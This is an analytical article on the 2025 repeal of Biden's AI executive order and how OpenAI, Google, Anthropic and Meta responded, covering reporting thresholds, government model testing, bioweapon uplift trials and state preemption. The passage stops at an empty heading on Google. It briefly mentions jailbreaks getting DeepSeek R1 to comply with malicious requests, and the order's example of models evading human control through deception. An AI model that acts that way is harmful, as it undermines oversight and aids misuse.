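# OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on the repeal of Executive Order 14110

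## The order, its repeal and what the companies said at the time

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main attempt to govern artificial intelligence. He signed it on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, it required companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and his administration then asked the public what should replace it.

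OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Meta (Llama) all build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the reporting rule was likely to apply to all four. Unlike the others, Meta let anyone download its main models.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta joined Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft in making voluntary commitments to the White House. These included security testing before release, sharing information about managing risks, and spending on cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. No statute backed the commitments. Three months later, the order made part of what the companies had promised a legal duty.

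### What developers had to report

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The rule is in section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one.

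The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

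A company in that position had to keep the government informed of its current and planned training work and of how it protected that work from intruders. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's capacity to copy itself.

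Section 4.2 was a disclosure rule. It did not require a licence or let the government block a release, and before NIST issued its guidelines it did not require companies to run any tests they had not chosen to run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone further in May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate committee that a new federal agency license the most powerful models.

In late January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Act to compel reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would require quarterly reports. The bureau had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

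### The thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a substitute until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. According to the Federal Register, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

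The order separately required anyone, including private individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered any cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The two main numbers are easy to put together. Training time is the number of operations a model needs, divided by the number the cluster performs each second:

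10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes the cluster runs at full capacity, which none does, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation the run takes 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 28.9 days. That rate is realistic, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% in its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. So a company with a cluster at the hardware threshold could train a model at the general model threshold in roughly a month. Training a biological model at the lower threshold for such models would take about 42 minutes on the same cluster.

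A cluster below the hardware threshold could still train a model that reached 10^26 operations, but more slowly. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, their combined capacity was 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, about a sixth of the hardware threshold. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about six months to reach 10^26 operations. It therefore made sense to have both rules. Through the hardware rule, the government would learn who could train a very large model quickly, and the model rule would also cover a developer who trained one slowly on less equipment.

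Meta said it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that Llama model, less than two-fifths of the order's 10^26 threshold for models. For Meta, at least, the threshold affected only the next generation of models.

### What the companies said in 2023

The White House put together a list of supportive statements about the order. It contains nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

Google responded publicly through Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, who said that the company was reviewing the order, was confident that its existing practices would fit the order's principles, and looked forward to working with government agencies. His response was welcoming but cautious, and he took no position on whether the government should be able to compel companies to share test results.

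NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the order from the start. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called it a wish list of red tape that would keep new companies out of the market and greatly expand federal power over innovation. His words should not be attributed to Google or Meta, since NetChoice speaks for many members and takes a harder line on regulation than some of them do in public. Still, Google was offering constructive engagement in its own name while helping to fund a group that attacked the order.

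A few days after the signing, Altman wrote on X that the order had some great parts, but warned the government to take care not to slow down smaller companies and research teams when carrying it out. He added that he favoured regulating frontier systems and opposed regulatory capture (the bending of rules to suit the firms they cover). This was qualified support for roughly the part of the order that mattered most to OpenAI, since the 10^26 threshold spared small developers almost by design.

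Anthropic welcomed the order in a post in early November 2023 that also covered the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In April 2023, the company had already urged Congress to give NIST more money to work out how to measure and test AI systems, and Biden's order assigned that work to NIST.

Meta left the least on record, and no company statement on the order from those weeks has been found. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, signed a joint statement defending open AI models, which the Mozilla Foundation published on 31 October 2023. But the signatories were thinking of the Bletchley summit, and the statement is better evidence of LeCun's opinion of openness than of Meta's opinion of a reporting rule.

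### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

Two days after the signing, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The Commerce Department set it up largely to do the testing and standards work that the order had assigned to NIST. The order itself had not created the institute, so its repeal in 2025 did not automatically abolish the institute.

The institute could not require any developer to submit a model. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate them. Altman said on X that it was important for this to happen at the national level, a remark clearly aimed at the state bills then under debate, above all California's. By the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had published tests of an upgraded Claude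 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The American institute announced no such agreement with Google or Meta in 2024.

The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute by its own decision and could close it the same way. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore wrote to Congress asking it to establish the institute in law by the end of the year. The organisers were Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association to which Google and Meta belong. Congress did not pass such a law by then.

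The letter is probably the best evidence from before the repeal of what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep. It requests protection for a body that tested models by consent but does not defend the order's power to compel reports, and supporting one does not require supporting the other.

### The revocation

Trump's repeal cannot have surprised any of the four companies, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it. He repealed the order through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) in the list (Federal Register, 2025), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI.

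The administration gave its reasons three days later, on 23 January, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) describes the revoked AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". A White House fact sheet of the same day called the requirements of Biden's order unnecessarily burdensome. Two weeks later, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) stated that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI" through burdensome requirements that restricted development and deployment. This seems to overstate the effect of section 4.2. Reports took staff time and put sensitive information in government hands, but a company that filed them could train and release what it liked. The complaint applies better to other parts of the order. Section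 4.3, for example, told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for the owners of critical infrastructure.

The repeal on 20 January ended the instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports, and with it the reason for the unfinished quarterly reporting rule. The Defense Production Act is a statute and remained law, so a later president could use it the same way.

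The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under the old order. Executive Order 14148 directed the heads of two White House policy councils to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI, directed Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

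Neither of Trump's orders mentions the AI Safety Institute, so it stayed open but was subject to the review. It survived, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The 2024 agreements also remained in place after the repeal. An Anthropic page dated 28 August 2025 lists CAISI among the outside bodies that had tested the company's models, as does the July 2026 version.

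The repeal affected the four companies differently, at least on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer had a legal duty to report to the government, but they still had a working arrangement under which it saw their models before release. Google and Meta had announced no such arrangement, so the repeal left them with voluntary promises. These included the commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which both companies had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and which cover sharing information with trusted actors, including home governments.

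### Silence on the repeal, and a change to Anthropic's website

No direct statement on the revocation from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta in January 2025 has come to light. Their silence is weak evidence that they welcomed it, though some people inside these companies may well have been relieved. All four had strong reasons not to criticise a new president in his first week, whatever they thought of the order. Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were guests at the inauguration on the day of the repeal, and the next day Sam Altman of OpenAI stood in the White House with Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

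The closest thing to a reaction concerned the older, voluntary commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported on 6 March that several technology companies, which it did not name, had confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. The article focused on Anthropic as an apparent exception. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies for broken promises, had noticed that Anthropic no longer listed the 2023 White House commitments on its Transparency Hub, the web page where it tracks its pledges. The missing commitments included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The page still listed Biden-era commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

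Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied in the same thread on X, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion." He added that the company was working on a fix and continued to follow the commitments. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but in the quoted words Clark only denied a change of policy and did not say how the text came to disappear.

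Anthropic did make the fix, and its Transparency Hub of 28 August 2025 lists the "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" as the fourth of eight sets of pledges. The rest of the page makes little use of them. Where the company explains how it tests models and assesses catastrophic risk, it cites its pledges to the G7 and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The episode therefore gives little support to the idea that Anthropic dropped its promises to please the new administration. It does show how easily a voluntary commitment can disappear from public view, for a few weeks or permanently, when the only public record of it is the company's own website.

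### The call for comments

Executive Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write a replacement, the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had requested comments on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March. Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, described the plan in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) as the first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance".

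The terms of the request affect how much can be inferred from the answers. OSTP, whose notice was published by the National Science Foundation, allowed each organisation one response of no more than 15 pages and asked for the "highest priority policy actions". Companies therefore had to choose what to include, and what each put first is some indication of its priorities. The suggested topics included chips, energy, export controls, risks, regulation, safety standards and national security, so anyone who wanted to defend government testing could do so, but OSTP did not ask whether to bring back the reporting rule or keep the AI Safety Institute.

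Respondents also knew the administration's view of the old order. The same notice said the plan was meant partly to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation, and it had already condemned Biden's order on that ground. Each response had to include a statement approving it for public release. The responses are lobbying documents written for a particular administration and for the public record, and a company that privately regretted the repeal had good reason to phrase its requests in terms of dominance and security.

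According to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, more than 10,000 people and organisations replied, and OSTP published their comments on 24 April 2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all replied. Anthropic introduced its recommendations by forecasting that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

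## Anthropic: keep government testing and the AI Safety Institute

Anthropic filed its ten-page comment on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline, and put government testing first among its requests. The comment starts with a forecast about "powerful AI", which Anthropic (2025) defined as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Such a system could use any interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

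Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This is a little more cautious than the summary on its website, which omits "could".

### From the forecast to government testing

Anthropic expected dramatic advances in AI over the next two to four years, particularly in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Because capability tends to rise with the resources used in training (a pattern researchers call scaling laws), it expected these advances in many developers' models, including some Chinese models and some that anyone could download. It concluded that the government must be able to assess any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic, both for threats and for uses that might help American agencies.

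The predicted arrival date of powerful AI is the least certain premise, but the conclusion does not depend on it much. Hiring experts and building secure computing take time, and a government that started early would lose little if powerful AI arrived in 2030 instead.

Jack Clark, who is also Anthropic's head of policy, explained six months later why the companies cannot do this testing themselves. In written replies to a House committee, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) conceded that the company's national-security expertise was limited compared with the government's, and argued that officials should develop tests that people broadly accept as legitimate.

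The comment contains four requests on testing:

- Preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and build on its agreements with Anthropic and other American developers.
- Direct NIST to develop national-security evaluations and a protocol for running them systematically, working with developers, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security.
- Make sure the government has the classified cloud and on-site computing it needs to test powerful models thoroughly.
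- Hire a team with expertise in both national security and AI.

Some of this work has to be classified, such as testing for nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear or radiological risks itself. According to its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report on the model it released in February 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models since February 2024 and shares only high-level results and guidance with the company.

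Biden had already ordered much of this work, so Anthropic was asking Trump to continue part of a programme he had just revoked. Section 4.1 of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, called for the NIST testing guidelines and for the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI.

### A duty to test, on one condition

Anthropic went beyond voluntary testing in a single sentence, writing that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national-security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". The government would need the means to produce and weigh that evidence before anyone could decide whether to require testing.

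This differs from the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which applied to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, whether or not anyone had found a danger. Anthropic's proposal would have required companies to run the tests, but only after evidence of critical risk. It would therefore have demanded more of developers than the repealed rule did, but it would have applied later, if at all.

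Anthropic did not define a critical risk, name who would judge the evidence, or explain what should happen to a model that did badly. Its approach is also partly circular, because the best evidence comes from testing, and until a duty exists, an American company with a dangerous unreleased model can withhold that evidence. Anthropic's answer was to build the government's capacity first, which works as long as the companies that matter agree to take part.

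Anthropic had asked for stronger measures in October 2024. *The case for targeted regulation*, which the comment cites in a footnote, urged governments to act within eighteen months and to require developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some mechanism for checking their accuracy. By March 2025 the company was asking the administration only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they developed, tested and secured their models. The repealed reporting rule covered roughly the same subjects, but it was compulsory.

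### The evidence from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

As one of its two pieces of evidence, Anthropic told the White House that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The numbers are in the model's system card rather than in Anthropic's comment.

Anthropic ran controlled trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from an outside company, Sepal AI. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. The trials therefore measured what the model could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

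| Participants | Average score, internet only | Average score, internet and Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 |

Access to the model roughly doubled the scores, and one Anthropic employee reached 91%. But Anthropic had decided in advance that only an average of at least 80% would indicate a dangerous level of ability. It also judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that one of five times or more would add significant risk. A fivefold improvement was impossible on this test, since people who scored 24% unaided would have needed 120%. Both groups fell short of the 2.8 limit, which would have required an average of about 67% for the Sepal group and 76% for the employees.

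No participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. In the trials, the model also did about as well as its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and matched it on one set of questions about virology and another about biological weapons. The "concerning improvements" are easier to see over a full year. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that in that time Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it at troubleshooting virology experiments.

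The comment includes none of these qualifications. It also omits the company's overall conclusion that the model was far enough from the danger threshold to need only its existing level of protection, ASL-2 on Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. Thirteen days after filing the comment, Anthropic wrote in the red-team post that current models fell short of the point at which it would consider them a substantially elevated risk to national security. White House officials who read only the comment would have been more alarmed than the results justified.

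The comment also overstates how far outside testing confirmed Anthropic's findings. Anthropic wrote that it had validated them through exercises with the American and British institutes, but in the system card it claimed only that the institutes' testing had contributed to its understanding of the model. The comment's footnote cites the June 2024 announcement of an older model, published eight months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

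Still, Anthropic seems to have been sincerely worried. According to Hvylya, a news site citing an investigation by *TIME*, it held the model back for ten days while staff studied the trial results. Anthropic also warned in the system card of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. This is weaker than showing that the model would help them, but it fits the trend described in the comment.

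### The evidence from DeepSeek R1

The other piece of evidence concerned DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the podcast ChinaTalk that R1's performance was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", according to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025).

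The comment again gives no figures. Clark gave Congress some in September 2025, for an updated version called R1-0528. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation, and it refused 4. Two Claude 4 models refused more, 13 and 12, but that was still only about half. Haley Stevens, the congresswoman who had asked about DeepSeek, had assumed that American models consistently refused such requests.

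NIST later found a wider gap with a different test. It reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic had asked for this kind of federal assessment of foreign models.

R1's willingness to answer did not show that it could help. Anthropic acknowledged in the comment that R1 had no direct capabilities relevant to national security, and Clark told Congress that it posed no materially new risk. The evidence is therefore strongest when Claude's and DeepSeek's results are considered together. Claude's results suggested that models were getting better at dangerous biology, and DeepSeek's suggested that a developer might release a capable model with few safeguards.

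That is a good argument for government testing, because testers can download an open model and examine it without anyone's permission. It is a weaker argument for imposing a duty on developers, at least as a response to DeepSeek, because an American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that publishes its model online.

### Chips, security and electricity

Anthropic's other security requests mainly aimed to keep advanced AI away from China. It wanted export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, more money for enforcement, and anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the number of chips that many countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, or about $40 million. To protect its models from theft, it proposed classified channels between AI laboratories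 and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new NIST security standards.

Amodei connected the chip controls to safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, he told the host, Jordan Schneider, that with a two-year lead over China, the United States might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe, but that neither country could risk slowing down if the two were level.

Anthropic called for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, when it expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts. It also recommended much wider use of AI in government and better data on AI's economic effects.

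### Biden's order and state laws

The comment never mentions Executive Order 14110 or its repeal. Anthropic did ask the White House to use the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden's staff had drafted because section 4.8 of the order required it. The company seems to have been defending the parts of Biden's policy it valued while avoiding mention of the order they came from.

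Anthropic also took no position on whether federal law should displace state AI laws, known as federal preemption, which was central to OpenAI's comment a week later. But in the October 2024 post, Anthropic had preferred a single federal law, accepted that such a law could preempt state rules, and wanted the states to act if Congress was too slow.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. Clark had published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state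 regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Amodei answered in a statement that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company still preferred a national standard.

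The charge doesn't fit the March 2025 comment well. The four testing requests would have cost the government money and developers very little, and none would have let an official keep a rival's model off the market. "Fear-mongering" is also too strong. The comment was selective, but Anthropic published the reassuring results itself, some before it filed the comment and some within two weeks afterward.

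Sacks had a stronger case about who would benefit from a duty to test. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, noted that such a rule would change little for Anthropic, which already submitted models to government testers. Google and Meta had announced no such arrangement and might have had more to do. Amodei had also told Schneider that when one company looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have a reason to go after the others. He was explaining how a good example spreads, but a competitor could reasonably take the remark as a threat.

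Amodei's reply addresses only part of this argument. A revenue exemption protects small companies but not a large rival such as Meta. Most startups that buy Claude are not trying to replace it, so Anthropic could need those customers and still gain from obstacles to the startups that compete with it. None of this proves a commercial motive, because a company that sincerely believed in testing would probably have started early too, and would benefit from a mandate in the same way.

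Amodei was asking for more by July 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models but conceded that one would protect American companies from competition. In June, Trump had signed an order that kept testing voluntary and, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), did not authorize mandatory licensing.

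In August, answering criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed down frontier companies and favoured smaller ones. In the debate that followed, Sacks, who had left government, called any regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison counters the claim that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't address delay, which depends on how many qualified testers the government has. Sacks's objection is fairer to the 2026 proposal than to the 2025 comment, in which Anthropic had asked the government to hire the testers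 first.

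## OpenAI, Google and Meta: fewer state rules, voluntary testing and open models

OpenAI and Google dated their comments 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic filed. Like Anthropic, they wanted the federal government to be able to test frontier models. But they also asked for federal preemption of state laws on those models, and neither suggested that testing should ever become compulsory. Meta's main concern was staying free to publish its models' weights.

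### The exchange OpenAI proposed

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made federal preemption the first of five proposals in the company's 15-page comment. Under this proposal, AI companies would share knowledge and access with the federal government in exchange for relief from state regulation. By OpenAI's count, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

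The Commerce Department would run the arrangement with the White House's AI czar, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would get a single "front door" to the federal government's security and economic experts. Those that chose to take part would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and agencies would set up testing facilities on their own secure premises. The government would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models and check foreign models for back doors.

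In return, companies would receive:

- Tools and classified intelligence to help them deal with cyberattacks, weapons risks and Chinese espionage.
- An easier path to government contracts, including national-security work.
- Strong protection for any information they shared, and fewer obstacles to their own research on national-security subjects.
- Protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

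The contracts themselves mattered to OpenAI. Elsewhere in the comment, Lehane complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector. He also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

The government already had some of what OpenAI was offering. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the AI Safety Institute was still in force. The government stood to gain mainly by adding developers that had not yet signed up. Testing might also have become more permanent, since a company can leave a voluntary agreement but would hesitate if it stood to lose contracts and legal protection.

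Lehane did not say which models a participating company would have to submit, how early, or what would happen if testers found something dangerous. As he worded it, a company might gain protection from state law by sharing very little, and the public might never know. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their 2024 agreements, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told GZERO Media (2024) that he was concerned about how opaque such arrangements were. The confidentiality OpenAI wanted would probably have made them more opaque.

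Preemption was also only one part of the liability protection, and Lehane did not list the others. It is unclear, for example, whether someone harmed by a participant's model could still have sued under ordinary state negligence law.

OpenAI had put preemption in the title of its first proposal, but Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that it "will require an act of Congress". Trump could offer companies intelligence, contracts and testing facilities through his own agencies, but he could only ask Congress for preemption, as he later did. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who supported preemption, expected the law to be hard to draft. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), he warned that Congress would have to define "AI" and decide whether to displace every state AI law or only those on certain subjects.

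OpenAI never mentioned Executive Order 14110. The old reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, and OpenAI wanted Trump to use another part of that Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear.

### The 781 bills

The 781 were proposals rather than laws, and many had little to do with frontier models. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) gave a newer count of 893 bills in 48 states, compared with 734 in all of 2024. The bills covered subjects such as political deception, sexual deepfakes and the use of AI to manage utilities during natural disasters. Some promoted AI, including one that encouraged using AI to search school libraries for objectionable content.

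Lehane's specific request was much narrower, covering state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". His one example was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. Preempting such regulations would not have affected the deepfake and school library bills. Lehane also asked for a guarantee that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in AI, which could cover almost anything. Either OpenAI wanted far more than it spelled out, or it was citing hundreds of bills that its specific request would not affect.

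The complaints still had some basis. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Nguyen that he knew of no other policy area in which legislators had introduced 800 bills within 70 days. Companies have to track such bills even if most fail. Roberts warned of 50 different safety standards and 50 sets of reporting requirements. Altman later told Senator Ted Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Don't Trust Trump, Don't Trust Big Tech*.

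For frontier safety, though, the patchwork was hypothetical, because no state had a law like SB 1047 in force in March 2025. A better argument for OpenAI was that a single large state could set national policy without a vote from anyone outside it. Nguyen noted that SB 1047 would have applied to any frontier developer doing business in California, which in practice meant every AI laboratory in the country. That is a serious objection to state regulation, but it is nearly the opposite of the patchwork complaint, because every developer would have been following the same law.

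Lehane also argued that state laws helped China, since states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same is true of federal laws, so the argument is a reason for light regulation in general and gives little support to the idea that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate.

### SB 1047 and the four companies

SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and allowed California's attorney general to sue. It would have demanded much more than the federal reporting rule, which set no standard of care.

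OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to California legislators, arguing that it would hamper the industry's growth and American leadership. Meta wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta had more at stake than its rivals because it cannot control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics feared the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing open-weight models.

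Nguyen wrote that Anthropic "ended up backing" the bill, which slightly overstates its support. After Wiener amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Google's position is the least well documented. Press reports at the time mentioned a letter from Google to Wiener raising concerns, and Fortune (2024) counted "a wide swath of Big Tech" among the critics.

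### Dean Ball's objection

Ball told Nguyen that OpenAI's proposal for preemption "confuses me a little bit". Federal law overrides state law in many fields, but usually a federal rule replaces the state one. Nguyen noted that OpenAI had proposed no national framework to replace the state laws it wanted to override.

Ball made this complaint although he did not want heavy regulation. He had criticised SB 1047 and went on to co-write the AI Action Plan, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) by FAI, his later employer. His new job was to shape OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

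OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment, but its proposal contained a fairly good answer. Lehane offered preemption only to "participating companies". Developers that refused to work with the federal government would have remained subject to state law. Those that took part would have had federal technical standards to work to, which can be read as a substitute for state law.

OpenAI made a similar argument later in 2025, when California was considering SB 53. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged the state to align its rules with emerging federal standards. According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice. Nathan Calvin of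 Encode, a nonprofit that worked on the bill, replied that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important safety and transparency requirements.

Calvin's reply points to the weakness in the 2025 proposal. A federal agreement is a fair substitute for a state law only if its requirements are comparable, and Lehane had described participation as "purely voluntary" without setting any minimum requirements. The plan also relied on state laws strict enough that companies would want to avoid them, and no state had such a law on frontier security when Lehane wrote.

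OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* later described another way to get uniform rules, in which similar laws in California, New York and Illinois could create "a de facto national standard". This would provide the standard Ball had found missing, though the states would write it.

### Google's federal framework and "home government" tests

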